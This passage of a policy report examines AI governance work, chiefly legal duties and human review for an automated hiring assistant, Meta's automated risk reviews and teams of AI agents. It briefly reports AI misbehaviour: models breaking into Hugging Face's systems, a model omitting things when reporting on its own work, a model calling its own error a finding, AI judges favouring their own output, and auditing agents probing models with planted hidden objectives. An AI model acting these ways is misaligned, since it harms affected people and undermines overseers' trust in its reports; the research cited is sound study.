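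The accord would not directly affect the hiring assistant. It covers frontier models and dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, so the laboratory that supplies the assistant's language model might sign it, but nobody has promised to test how the assistant ranks older women.

### Buyers

A large customer can get a developer to do governance work that no law requires. Suppose an employer pays the developer $600,000 a year and insists on a bias test for each of the product's four yearly releases, and each test costs the developer $15,000. The developer will almost certainly spend the $60,000, and once it has assigned an engineer and built the test, its 200 smaller customers benefit too.

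Buyers can only insist on what they know to ask for. Desai advises them to find out who carried out an assessment, what expertise the assessors had, which safeguards they examined and what they left out.

Sellers of assurance are trying to make the request easier. Desai describes a joint offering by the AICPA (the US accountants' association) and the company AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination, a common type of accountant's report on a company's security and related controls, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter.

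Buyers' interests also differ from those of the people the product affects. An employer wants to avoid lawsuits and fill its vacancies. It has no commercial reason to ask about a fault that harms rejected applicants if the applicants are unlikely to discover it.

### Incidents and staff warnings

An incident can change a company's practices within weeks, as happened at OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The pressure to change is strong because executives, journalists and lawyers are all watching. Duball reports that OpenAI now faces a class action over the break-in, and that Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

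After an incident, companies tend to focus on preventing a repeat of it. A developer whose chatbot gives an applicant the wrong test date will check dates carefully, but may learn nothing about how its product ranks applicants. Some harms also never become incidents, because there is no single event to report. If the assistant wrongly rejects 110 suitable women a week, each of them gets an ordinary rejection.

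Staff can warn of a problem earlier but can rarely compel anyone to act. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarizes, OpenAI employees raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the July break-in, but executives had called for faster testing and the company did not check security adequately. If the account is right, the warning had no effect until the break-in had done damage. As with Tumbler Ridge, though, the warning may seem more justified in hindsight than it did at the time.

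### How many people do this work?

The number of governance jobs depends heavily on who counts them and what they include. For the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which trains and certifies people in AI governance, worked with Credo AI, which sells governance software. Of the more than 670 people surveyed, 77% said their organisations were working on AI governance, rising to almost 90% among organisations that already used AI. People who answer such a survey are more likely than most to work in the field, and a yes could mean a team of 40 or one privacy lawyer who spends a few hours a week on it.

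Ahlawat and colleagues instead included engineers, researchers and product managers who worked on harms from AI products, and left out legal and policy teams. Five of their 26 interviewees were contractors or volunteers. Their study would therefore exclude the privacy lawyer, whom the association's survey would count. It would include a volunteer engineer who tests for bias, whom an employer might miss when counting job titles.

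Microsoft reported that nearly 350 of its employees worked on responsible AI in the spring of 2023, over a third of them full time. By the end of that year the total was more than 400, or roughly one employee in 550, and over half worked on it full time. But in March 2023, Schiffer and Newton reported in the newsletter *Platformer* that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product teams apply the company's principles and had about 30 members in 2020. Because the total can rise in the same year that a company loses a team close to its products, headcount is a poor measure of whether anyone can change a launch. Budgets would be a better guide to priorities, but companies rarely publish them separately.

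### Is the work mostly for show?

Sceptics have a good precedent in privacy. Companies appointed privacy officers, wrote policies and documented their procedures, and many went on collecting as much data as before. Ahlawat and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that these symbols of compliance gave consumers weak protection because they concerned procedures and left the products largely unchanged. On this view, a company that fills in model cards and holds review meetings gains legitimacy with little effort, and the paperwork may do harm if it leads regulators to believe that the problem is under control.

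Defenders reply that serious safety practice often starts as dull routine. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who also studied privacy officers, found that some of them had used internal audits and dedicated engineering teams to establish new norms. In software security, specialists built code-testing tools that they hoped engineers would adopt if they were easy to use. Once a check is routine, it no longer depends on a persuasive colleague, which the staff in these interviews lacked.

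Surgery provides better evidence than either argument because researchers have measured the effects of checklists. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams read it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) then examined 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government required hospitals to report their checklist use publicly. Nearly all reported using checklists almost all the time, but complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%, and the fall in deaths, from 0.71% to 0.65%, could have been due to chance.

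The hospitals in the earlier study had chosen to take part, and researchers helped their staff introduce the checklist. In Ontario, some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversation the boxes were meant to prompt. The checklist may also never have worked as well as the first results suggested, since that study had no control group. Either way, near-perfect compliance figures were compatible with almost no benefit, so an AI company shouldn't treat a full set of model cards as evidence that its products are safer.

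An AI company could test more rigorously whether its own paperwork reduces product faults. If it has 30 product teams, it could require a new bias test in 15 randomly chosen teams and wait six months before extending it to the rest. At the end of the six months, an outside auditor who didn't know which teams had used the test could examine all 30 products and compare the faults in the two groups.

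## How the scope of governance duties limits automated decisions

Lawmakers generally attach duties to automated decisions, such as an audit, a notice or a human review, rather than banning them. These duties usually apply only if software plays a large enough part in the decision. That threshold varies by jurisdiction, so an employer that uses the same hiring assistant in New York, Denver and Paris can have different duties to applicants in each city.

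### The tests of coverage

New York City's audit law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says a tool meets this test if its output is the only factor in the decision, if its output counts for more than any other factor, or if the employer uses it to override a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. The law does not cover an employer that gives equal weight to a tool's ranking, an interview and a work sample, but an outsider has no way to find out whether the recruiter in fact pays most attention to the ranking.

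California's rules on automated decisions cover software that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter does all this, the rules don't cover the tool.

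Colorado's test, whether the software "materially influences" the decision, is much broader, and the state's attorney general has made it harder to avoid. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rules the attorney general adopted on 19 November. If an employer looks at a person's score or rank before or during the decision, the state presumes that the score or rank influenced the outcome. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager who interviews every candidate and reviews their work samples as well as their AI scores can probably rebut the presumption, but one who hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't.

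An earlier draft, from October, presumed that the output had influenced the decision whenever the two agreed. Crenshaw objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this penalized accurate tools, since a recruiter who reached the same answer independently would look like one who had copied it. This was a good objection, but it has less force against a presumption that depends on whether the employer saw the score. A record of disagreeing with the software still helps an employer's case, though, and a recruiter with an accurate tool will have fewer disagreements to show. The recruiter could get better evidence by assessing a sample of 200 applications before seeing their scores.

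In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) had also asked for more than this, proposing that the test be whether a person can override the software, "not whether they routinely do so". But if recruiters could have overridden 10,000 rejections and overrode none, either the software is almost always right or nobody is reviewing its decisions.

It is unclear when Colorado will start enforcing its rules. Staney notes that they are adopted but not yet final, and that enforcement is on hold until two weeks after a judge rules in a lawsuit by xAI. The court granted the hold in April, when the lawsuit concerned the 2024 act. According to the National Law Review, the new act made many of xAI's claims moot by removing the duties xAI mainly objected to, so the hold may not last long.

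The European Union has the oldest of these tests. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In their guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities describe a case similar to the hiring assistant, in which an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to remove the unsuitable ones. A rejected applicant can then give her side, contest the decision and insist that a person intervene.

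Under the same guidelines, a decision is still "solely" automated if a person routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, an employer that nearly always follows the ranking may come under Article 22 even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

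In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to loosen the article so that an employer could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make automatic rejection easier to justify, but applicants would keep the right to human intervention.

### The hiring assistant under each test

The answers depend on what the assistant does:

| Test | Rejects applicants by itself | Ranks them for a recruiter | Only summarizes applications |
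|---|---|---|---|
| New York City: "substantially assist or replace" | Covered | Covered if the ranking outweighs or overrides everything else | Not covered, unless the summary includes a score or recommendation |
| California: "substantially replace" | Covered | Not covered if the recruiter is properly involved | Not covered |
| Colorado: "materially influence" | Covered | Presumed covered once the employer sees the ranking | Not covered, if it draws no inference that influences the decision |
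| GDPR: "solely" automated | Covered | Covered if the employer draws strongly on the ranking | Usually not covered |

A recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 400 ranked applications may be involved enough in those 20 decisions to take the ranking out of scope in New York or California. But the ranking was the only factor in rejecting the other 380, so an employer could truthfully say that a recruiter makes every hire while automatically rejecting 95% of its applicants.

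Summaries are harder to classify than they appear in the table. The Colorado General Assembly excluded tools that an individual uses "solely" to summarize, organize, translate or present information for human review. This exclusion clearly covers a summary such as "worked in payroll from 2021 to 2024". But "limited payroll experience" contains a judgement about the applicant, and a busy recruiter might reject her because of it.

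Crenshaw wants another exclusion, for tools that apply fixed rules set by people, such as an "if-then" cut-off. This exclusion is reasonable when a form asks applicants how many years they have worked. If a language model has to estimate the years from a résumé, it can get them wrong, and the fixed rule then rejects people because of the model's mistake.

### What counts as a review

Once Colorado's rules cover the assistant, a rejected applicant can ask for meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained and have authority to override the decision. She must consider the available and relevant primary evidence, which for a job applicant means reading the résumé, and must not default to the software's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data used and the main factors behind the output.

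Crenshaw says the act requires "only" a trained individual with authority to override. This leaves out the conditions about evidence and defaulting to the output, which are the most likely to change a result.

The employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". In its August draft, since revised, the Colorado Department of Law listed factors for judging this, including the harm to the applicant, whether it can be reversed, the cost of the review and the employer's size. The employer would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. The department would presume that a review was reasonable for severe and irreversible denials of a basic human need, but its examples are about housing, so a job applicant might not benefit.

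The draft also sought to keep the reviewer independent. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate, and senior managers could not steer the reviewer. AI could not assist the reviewer, a rule that Staney also finds in the adopted text. The employer has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review, and it may have filled the job by then. The draft called for suspending the original decision in the meantime "where possible".

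In one of the department's examples, which shows how little a review might involve, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at anything else. In hiring, a reviewer could similarly check only that an applicant scored 54 and the cut-off was 60. The applicant would do better if her request for review identified a specific error, such as a missing job, because under the draft the reviewer would then consider that evidence.

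By contrast, once the postponed duties in the EU's AI Act apply, Article 14 will require developers to design hiring software that people can oversee. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias in themselves, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But nobody has to review each rejection, so one recruiter could in principle oversee 100,000 applications from a dashboard. Article 14 also gives applicants no right to request a review.

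The two approaches catch different mistakes. The recruiter watching the dashboard could notice that the assistant rejects older women at three times the usual rate, which no one reviewing a single case would see. She would be unlikely to notice that it had overlooked a job that one applicant held in 2019.

### Automated share and labour saved

Any duty to review reduces the benefit of automation. The size of the reduction depends on who gets a review and how long it takes. The share of cases completed without any person handling them (the automated share) is easily confused with the fall in human working time compared with doing every case by hand (labour saved).

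Suppose an employer receives 100,000 applications and a recruiter needs ten minutes to assess each one by hand. Assessing them all would take 1,000,000 minutes. The assistant passes 10% of the applications to recruiters, who spend ten minutes on each. Of the other 90,000, it rejects 60%, or 54,000, and advances the remaining 36,000.

| Review of the assistant's rejections | Human minutes | Labour saved | Automated share |
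|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Ten minutes for the tenth of rejected applicants who ask | 154,000 | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Ten minutes for every rejection | 640,000 | 36% | 36% |
| One-minute sign-off for every rejection | 154,000 | 84.6% | 36% |

The last two rows have the same automated share because a person handles every rejection in both, but the employer in the last row spends a tenth as much time on each one. An employer that reported only the automated share could therefore make a quick sign-off look as careful as a full review.

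Reviews on request cost little compared with what the assistant saves. If recruiters cost $30 an hour, the assistant saves $450,000 of their time before any reviews. Reviewing the 5,400 applicants who ask costs $27,000, or 6% of that saving. An employer with these figures would struggle to argue that the reviews were commercially unreasonable.

Reviews on request take little total time mostly because few people get one. Suppose 5,400 of the 54,000 rejections are mistakes, and a ten-minute review catches 80% of them. Reviewing every rejection would correct 4,320 mistakes. If wrongly rejected applicants are no more likely to ask than anyone else, reviews on request would correct only 432. The one-minute sign-off, which takes the same total time as reviews on request, would have to catch 8% of the mistakes to do as well. If wrongly rejected applicants are three times as likely to ask as the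 average applicant, reviews on request would correct 1,296. The sign-off would then have to catch 24%, which seems unlikely with only a minute per application.

The assumption that a tenth will ask may be too high. The health research organisation KFF found that patients insured through the US government's online marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials and changed their decision on the other 44%. If only 1% of rejected applicants asked for a review, the employer would save 89.5% of the labour, almost as much as with no duty at all.

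### Leaving the scope of a law

An employer that wants to avoid these duties can add a nominal reviewer, narrow the tool or stop using it.

A test such as "solely" or "substantially replace" gives employers a reason to appoint a nominal reviewer. The one-minute sign-offs in the example take 900 hours, and if regulators accepted them as human involvement, the employer would owe no automated-decision notices, explanations or reviews. The journalist Hilke Schellmann said in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* that many New York employers use this loophole, claiming some human involvement and publishing no audit. She didn't give a count, and the low number of published audits doesn't show how many employers are avoiding the law.

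Better evidence that human review can exist in name only comes from outside hiring. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a doctor to examine a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna replied that the system sped up payments to doctors. In the same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic and applied Article 22 of the GDPR.

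Under Colorado's presumption, the employer would need evidence of an independent review of each of the 54,000 rejections to take the assistant out of scope. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take 9,000 hours. Accepting the duties would take 900 hours of reviews on request, plus the notices. Most employers with many applicants would find it less work to comply.

Employers could also narrow the tool so that it only writes summaries. Suppose these cut a recruiter's reading time from ten minutes to four per application. People would then handle all 100,000 applications, so the automated share would be zero, but the employer would still save 60% of the labour, compared with 36% if it automated the decisions and gave every rejection a full review. The duties would mostly disappear, although an applicant can miss out on an interview because a summary omits a previous job, just as they can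 because of a low score. No study seems to have counted how many employers have narrowed a tool to avoid these duties, but many will probably consider it because of the savings.

Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, told Columbia News Service in 2024 that New York's audit law had led some employers to abandon AI tools they were already using. This is second-hand evidence from one lawyer. It is also unclear whether applicants benefited. Some of Schulman's clients worried that they would go back to recruiting through alumni associations and word of mouth, which have a poor record on diversity.

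The researchers whose work Consumer Reports describes would define scope by function, covering any tool that ranks applicants, however much the employer relied on it. Employers would then gain nothing by adding a nominal reviewer, and regulators would not have to establish what a recruiter was thinking. The rule would also impose audits on employers who barely look at the ranking, and it would not address summaries. On balance it seems better than New York's test, because employers could no longer decide whether the law applied to them.

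### Does human review protect people?

All these rules assume that a person will notice when the software is wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He argued that the policies also do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors to the people overseeing them. He wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

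Evidence since then largely supports his pessimism about ordinary review. Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. In some conditions, the advice swayed even people who thought it was poor.

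These participants had no real job to fill. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy, and found in 2025 that the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. In interviews, participants said they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

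Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. But when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to beat both. A reviewer is therefore most useful when she has information that the software lacks, and a recruiter who sees only the score and a summary has less information than the software.

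Defenders of human review can point to workers who did catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. The staff also had other sources of information, including the call itself.

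In experiments by Agudo and colleagues (2024), people who made their own judgement before seeing an AI's wrong advice were more accurate than those who saw the advice first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced people's overreliance on AI by making them think before they saw or accepted its answer, but participants liked the most effective designs least. An employer that lets recruiters choose their own review method will therefore probably end up with a less effective one.

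Reviewers will accept more wrong automated decisions if a review requirement makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged, rather than just flag them, accepted more wrong suggestions. Colorado's August draft avoided this problem by requiring a written justification whether the reviewer confirmed the decision or overrode it.

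These studies are strong evidence against the quick sign-off and moderate evidence for a slower review in which the recruiter reads the application before seeing the score. None tested a review like Colorado's, where the applicant has explained what she thinks went wrong. An employer can test its own reviewers by adding to their ordinary work 100 applications that the assistant is known to have wrongly rejected. If the reviewers reverse 12 of those rejections, the review catches about 12% of such mistakes, and the employer shouldn't describe it as a safeguard.

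### The right to reach a person

Some customer service laws give customers a right to reach a person whenever they ask, regardless of how much software influenced a decision. Spain's Law 10/2025, passed in December 2025, applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms. They may not rely on automated answering alone, and they must answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt. An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which has applied since June 2026, gives consumers who deal with a chatbot or similar online tool the right to ask for a person before they sign a contract.

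A company gains nothing from a nominal reviewer here, because the customer knows whether she has reached a person. The company could still make the wait unbearably long, which is why Spain's time limit matters. Reaching a person also doesn't guarantee a solution if that person can only repeat what the chatbot said.

Some companies that automated their support have voluntarily brought people back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025, its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting so that customers could always speak to a person. Klarna still automated more of its other support while it added people, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work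 of 853 agents.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls. The union replied that calls were rising and that managers were having to answer them. In August, the bank had to reverse the cuts completely, admitting that the jobs had not been redundant and apologizing to the staff. It had apparently treated calls that the bot answered as labour saved, although customers often call again when a bot doesn't solve their problem.

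The hiring assistant's chat window would probably fall outside Spain's law, since an applicant isn't the employer's customer. Colorado's legislators included job applicants in their definition of "consumer", but applicants can request a review only after a rejection. That is too late for an applicant who needs extra time in a test and has to reach a recruiter before it starts.

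## How much of the governance work can be automated

AI can't replace a human reviewer where a law requires one. Most governance work has no such requirement, and a company can divide it into six parts, some of which AI does much more reliably than others.

| Part | For the hiring assistant | How much AI can do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting facts | Which data the ranking uses | Most of it, if the facts are in files |
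| Finding the applicable rules | Whether Colorado's act covers the ranking | A good first list for a lawyer to check |
| Running tests | Error rates for each group | Nearly all the running, less of the design |
| Drafting documents | The model card | Most of the text |
| Judging whether a risk is acceptable | Whether an 11% error rate for older women is low enough | Useful criticism, with known biases |
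| Answering for the decision | Explaining it to a court | None |

### Facts, rules and documents

An AI agent that can read the developer's code and design documents can fill in most of an intake form. It can list the parts of a résumé that the ranking uses, and update the list the day an engineer adds one. But it can't find what nobody wrote down, such as the fact that recruiters read only the top 20 applications. It may also leave things out, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in OpenAI's tests when it reported on its own work, so an engineer should check the form.

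Using AI to find rules is riskier because a wrong answer can look authoritative. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested leading AI legal research tools and found that each gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The tests date from 2024, so current tools are probably better. But even a perfect quotation of Colorado's act doesn't settle the harder question of whether the ranking "materially influences" a decision at a particular employer.

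Drafting model documentation is easier to automate. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), Liu and colleagues built a system that retrieves passages from a model's research paper and code repository, then has a language model use them to answer the card's questions. They collected about 4,800 existing model cards for comparison and reported that the generated cards were more complete, objective and faithful to the sources.

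An AI-generated model card can only rearrange what the developer recorded. If nobody broke down the error rates by age, the card will have the same gap, and a fluent paragraph may hide it better than an empty field would. Engineers also lose the benefit of thinking through the questions, which is why Gebru and colleagues didn't want datasheets automated. AI could sensibly draft the factual fields while an engineer writes the limitations.

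### Tests

Software is well suited to a bias audit's calculations. Given a table of applicants and outcomes, it can calculate all 23 of New York City's impact ratios in a second and repeat the calculations after every update. The auditing firm Eticas built a tool for this, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) say in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that it costs a fraction of a manual audit. They sell the tool and give no figures for its price or accuracy.

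Automation doesn't solve several problems with New York City's bias audits. The city doesn't specify where or when the records must come from, and some published audits seemed to use applicants from outside New York. Auditors are allowed to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the census figures that Eticas uses, eight of the 16 combinations of race and sex fall below that threshold, and they include almost 350,000 residents. If the applicants resemble the city's population, software that applies the exclusion will drop all eight groups every time. The impact ratio covers only the tool's own step in hiring, so it can't show who got the job after the interviews.

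The firm also has to trust the records its clients supply. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators rerun a small random sample of audited systems alongside the developer and the auditor. These reruns seem more important for automated audits than for manual ones, because an automated audit may finish without anyone looking closely at the records.

Behaviour audits are harder to automate. In an automated audit, an AI agent questions another model, tries to provoke bad conduct and reports what it finds. Anthropic tested three such agents on models in which researchers had planted faults (*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

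| What the agent had to do | Success |
|---|---|
| Discover a model's hidden objective in an open-ended investigation | 13% alone, 42% when another agent combined many investigations |
| Write a test that tells a faulty model from a normal one | 88% |
| Find planted quirks by probing widely | 7 out of 10 |

In an earlier exercise, four human teams had up to three days to discover the hidden objective. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. The AI agents were much better at testing for a known fault than at discovering an unknown one. Newer agents presumably do better, but researchers can calculate a success rate only for faults they planted. If an agent finds nothing wrong with a real model, the laboratory can't tell whether the model is sound.

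An automated tester can also mistake its own error for a result. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment that the research group Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra run on other models. Astra set the text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then treated these failures as a key finding about the models. The same mistake could be serious in a bias test. If older applicants had longer résumés, which exceeded the limit more often, the tester might report a bias against them that came entirely from its own settings.

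### Judging whether a risk is acceptable

AI has become good at criticizing human work. King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews of scholarly articles with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors considered unusually good, in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

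A safety reviewer does similar work when she looks for flaws in a product team's evidence, so AI can probably help her. But a journal reviewer can read the whole article, while much of a product's risk depends on how customers will use it. Deciding whether an 11% error rate is low enough also means weighing the employer's savings against the losses of the women the assistant wrongly rejects. Better criticism can inform that decision without settling how much each side's interests should count.

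AI judges also have a bias toward their own output, which matters when they review other AI systems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which Epoch AI published in November, reports a test of six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The models preferred their own output to better human work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

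The best average in October had been 65%, so the quality of the work is rising fast. Self-preference may not decline as models improve. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

Suppose a model drafts the hiring assistant's model card and an engineer rewrites the section on limitations. If the same model then compares the two versions, it may favour its own draft even though the engineer's is better. Hiding who wrote each version might not help, because Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models can recognize their own writing. The company would do better to use another laboratory's model for the comparison, and to have a person decide when its assessment differs from the engineer's.

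### Meta's risk reviews

The most public attempt to automate safety reviews is at Meta. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, NPR, May 2025) describes internal documents showing that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human assessors had to approve updates before they reached billions of users.

Under Meta's new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, for example if the risks are new or the team wants more feedback. Meta was considering automated reviews even for AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about users in the European Union would stay with its headquarters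 in Ireland.

The share of reviews automated can be much higher than the share of labour saved. If 90 simple reviews take an hour each and ten complex ones take 20 hours each, the total is 290 hours. Automating all the simple ones covers 90% of the reviews but saves 90 hours, or 31% of the labour.

#### The objections

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't primarily judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore more harm. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could cut duplicated effort but wanted people to check it.

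*Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), from the privacy group EPIC, argues that AI can't identify new risks because it only reproduces patterns. That is too strong for the models of late 2026, since GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown security flaws. The paper's argument about old risks is better. A reviewing model trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to accept whatever the company had accepted, including chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. The paper also argues that Meta's leaders remain accountable for the company's policies, however advanced the AI.

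#### Meta's reply

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write rules in advance, for example on when a product must delete data, and a system applies them. Anything the system flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person.

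Even if people write every governance rule, a system still has to decide which rules apply to a project, and it relies on the product team's answers to do so. If a team doesn't mention that teenagers will use a feature, the system may apply the wrong rules even when it works as designed.

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, reportedly more than 100 (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff that technology could now handle routine processes, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025).

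*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026) is Meta's fullest account of how it automates this work. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Its AI fills in forms, finds the relevant requirements, and looks for problems in proposals and code before testing. In most cases the AI does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Meta intends manual work to be "the fallback — not the default".

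How much protection the experts provide depends on how long they spend on each review. Suppose Meta conducts 30,000 reviews a year and AI does a first pass on 27,000 of them. One full-time expert checking all 27,000 would have less than five minutes for each, while 20 experts sharing the work would have about an hour and a half. Protti doesn't say how long the experts spend, how many there are or how often they overrule the AI.

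#### Error figures

Meta says the new process is more accurate but does not appear to have published an error rate for it or for the human reviews it replaced. The closest figures are for content moderation, where AI decides whether posts break Meta's rules. The company says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Employees told *The Guardian* that the change had been a "mess" and that AI missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts it shouldn't have.

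Both could be true, since an average can improve while the results in some languages get worse. The 13% reduction in mistakes also means little without the human error rate. If people made 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the AI would make 87, and some of those might be more serious. The result may also not apply to risk review, because moderators can compare thousands of similar posts, while a risk reviewer may never see the same product twice.

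Meta's wider staffing plans are another reason for caution about its forecasts. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company explored cutting some teams by up to 60% but cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered.

### Who is responsible when agents do the work

Nobody can fine an AI agent or question it in court, so a person or company has to answer for each decision. Assigning responsibility within a team of AI agents also helps, because otherwise each agent may attend only to its own part of the work.

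Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They told the agents to make it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Doing both was impossible, so the software showed which goal the agents had sacrificed. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of one project manager and eight coders.

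Teams of agents running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent on the same model. The test included 28 sepsis patients, so teams missed about 17 more. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice the harm and try to fix it. Across the five models tested, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

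The researchers then changed how the teams worked:

| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 12.5, which could be due to chance |
| A written safety specification from the project manager | 15 |
| A safety lead who could change any part of the program | 26 |
| Both the specification and the lead | 32 |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. This is a reason for companies to be wary of counting a second agent's approval as a safeguard.

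Naming a lead without adding a specification worked better for some models than others. On a second task, a news recommender, combining the two was again the most reliable change, but the gaps were smaller and lapses in responsibility explained less of them. All the models were Anthropic's, and the goals were designed to conflict. Still, naming a lead is a simple precaution. A developer with one agent testing for bias, another writing the model card and a third drafting notices should make one of them responsible for the whole product and have it report to a named person who can stop the launch.

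### When review becomes the bottleneck

The pressure to automate review grows as AI speeds up everything else. Suppose a release takes 50 days, and review takes 20% of that time:

| | Other work | Review | Total | Speed of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 days | 10 days | 50 days | 1 |
| Other work becomes ten times faster | 4 days | 10 days | 14 days | 3.6 times faster |
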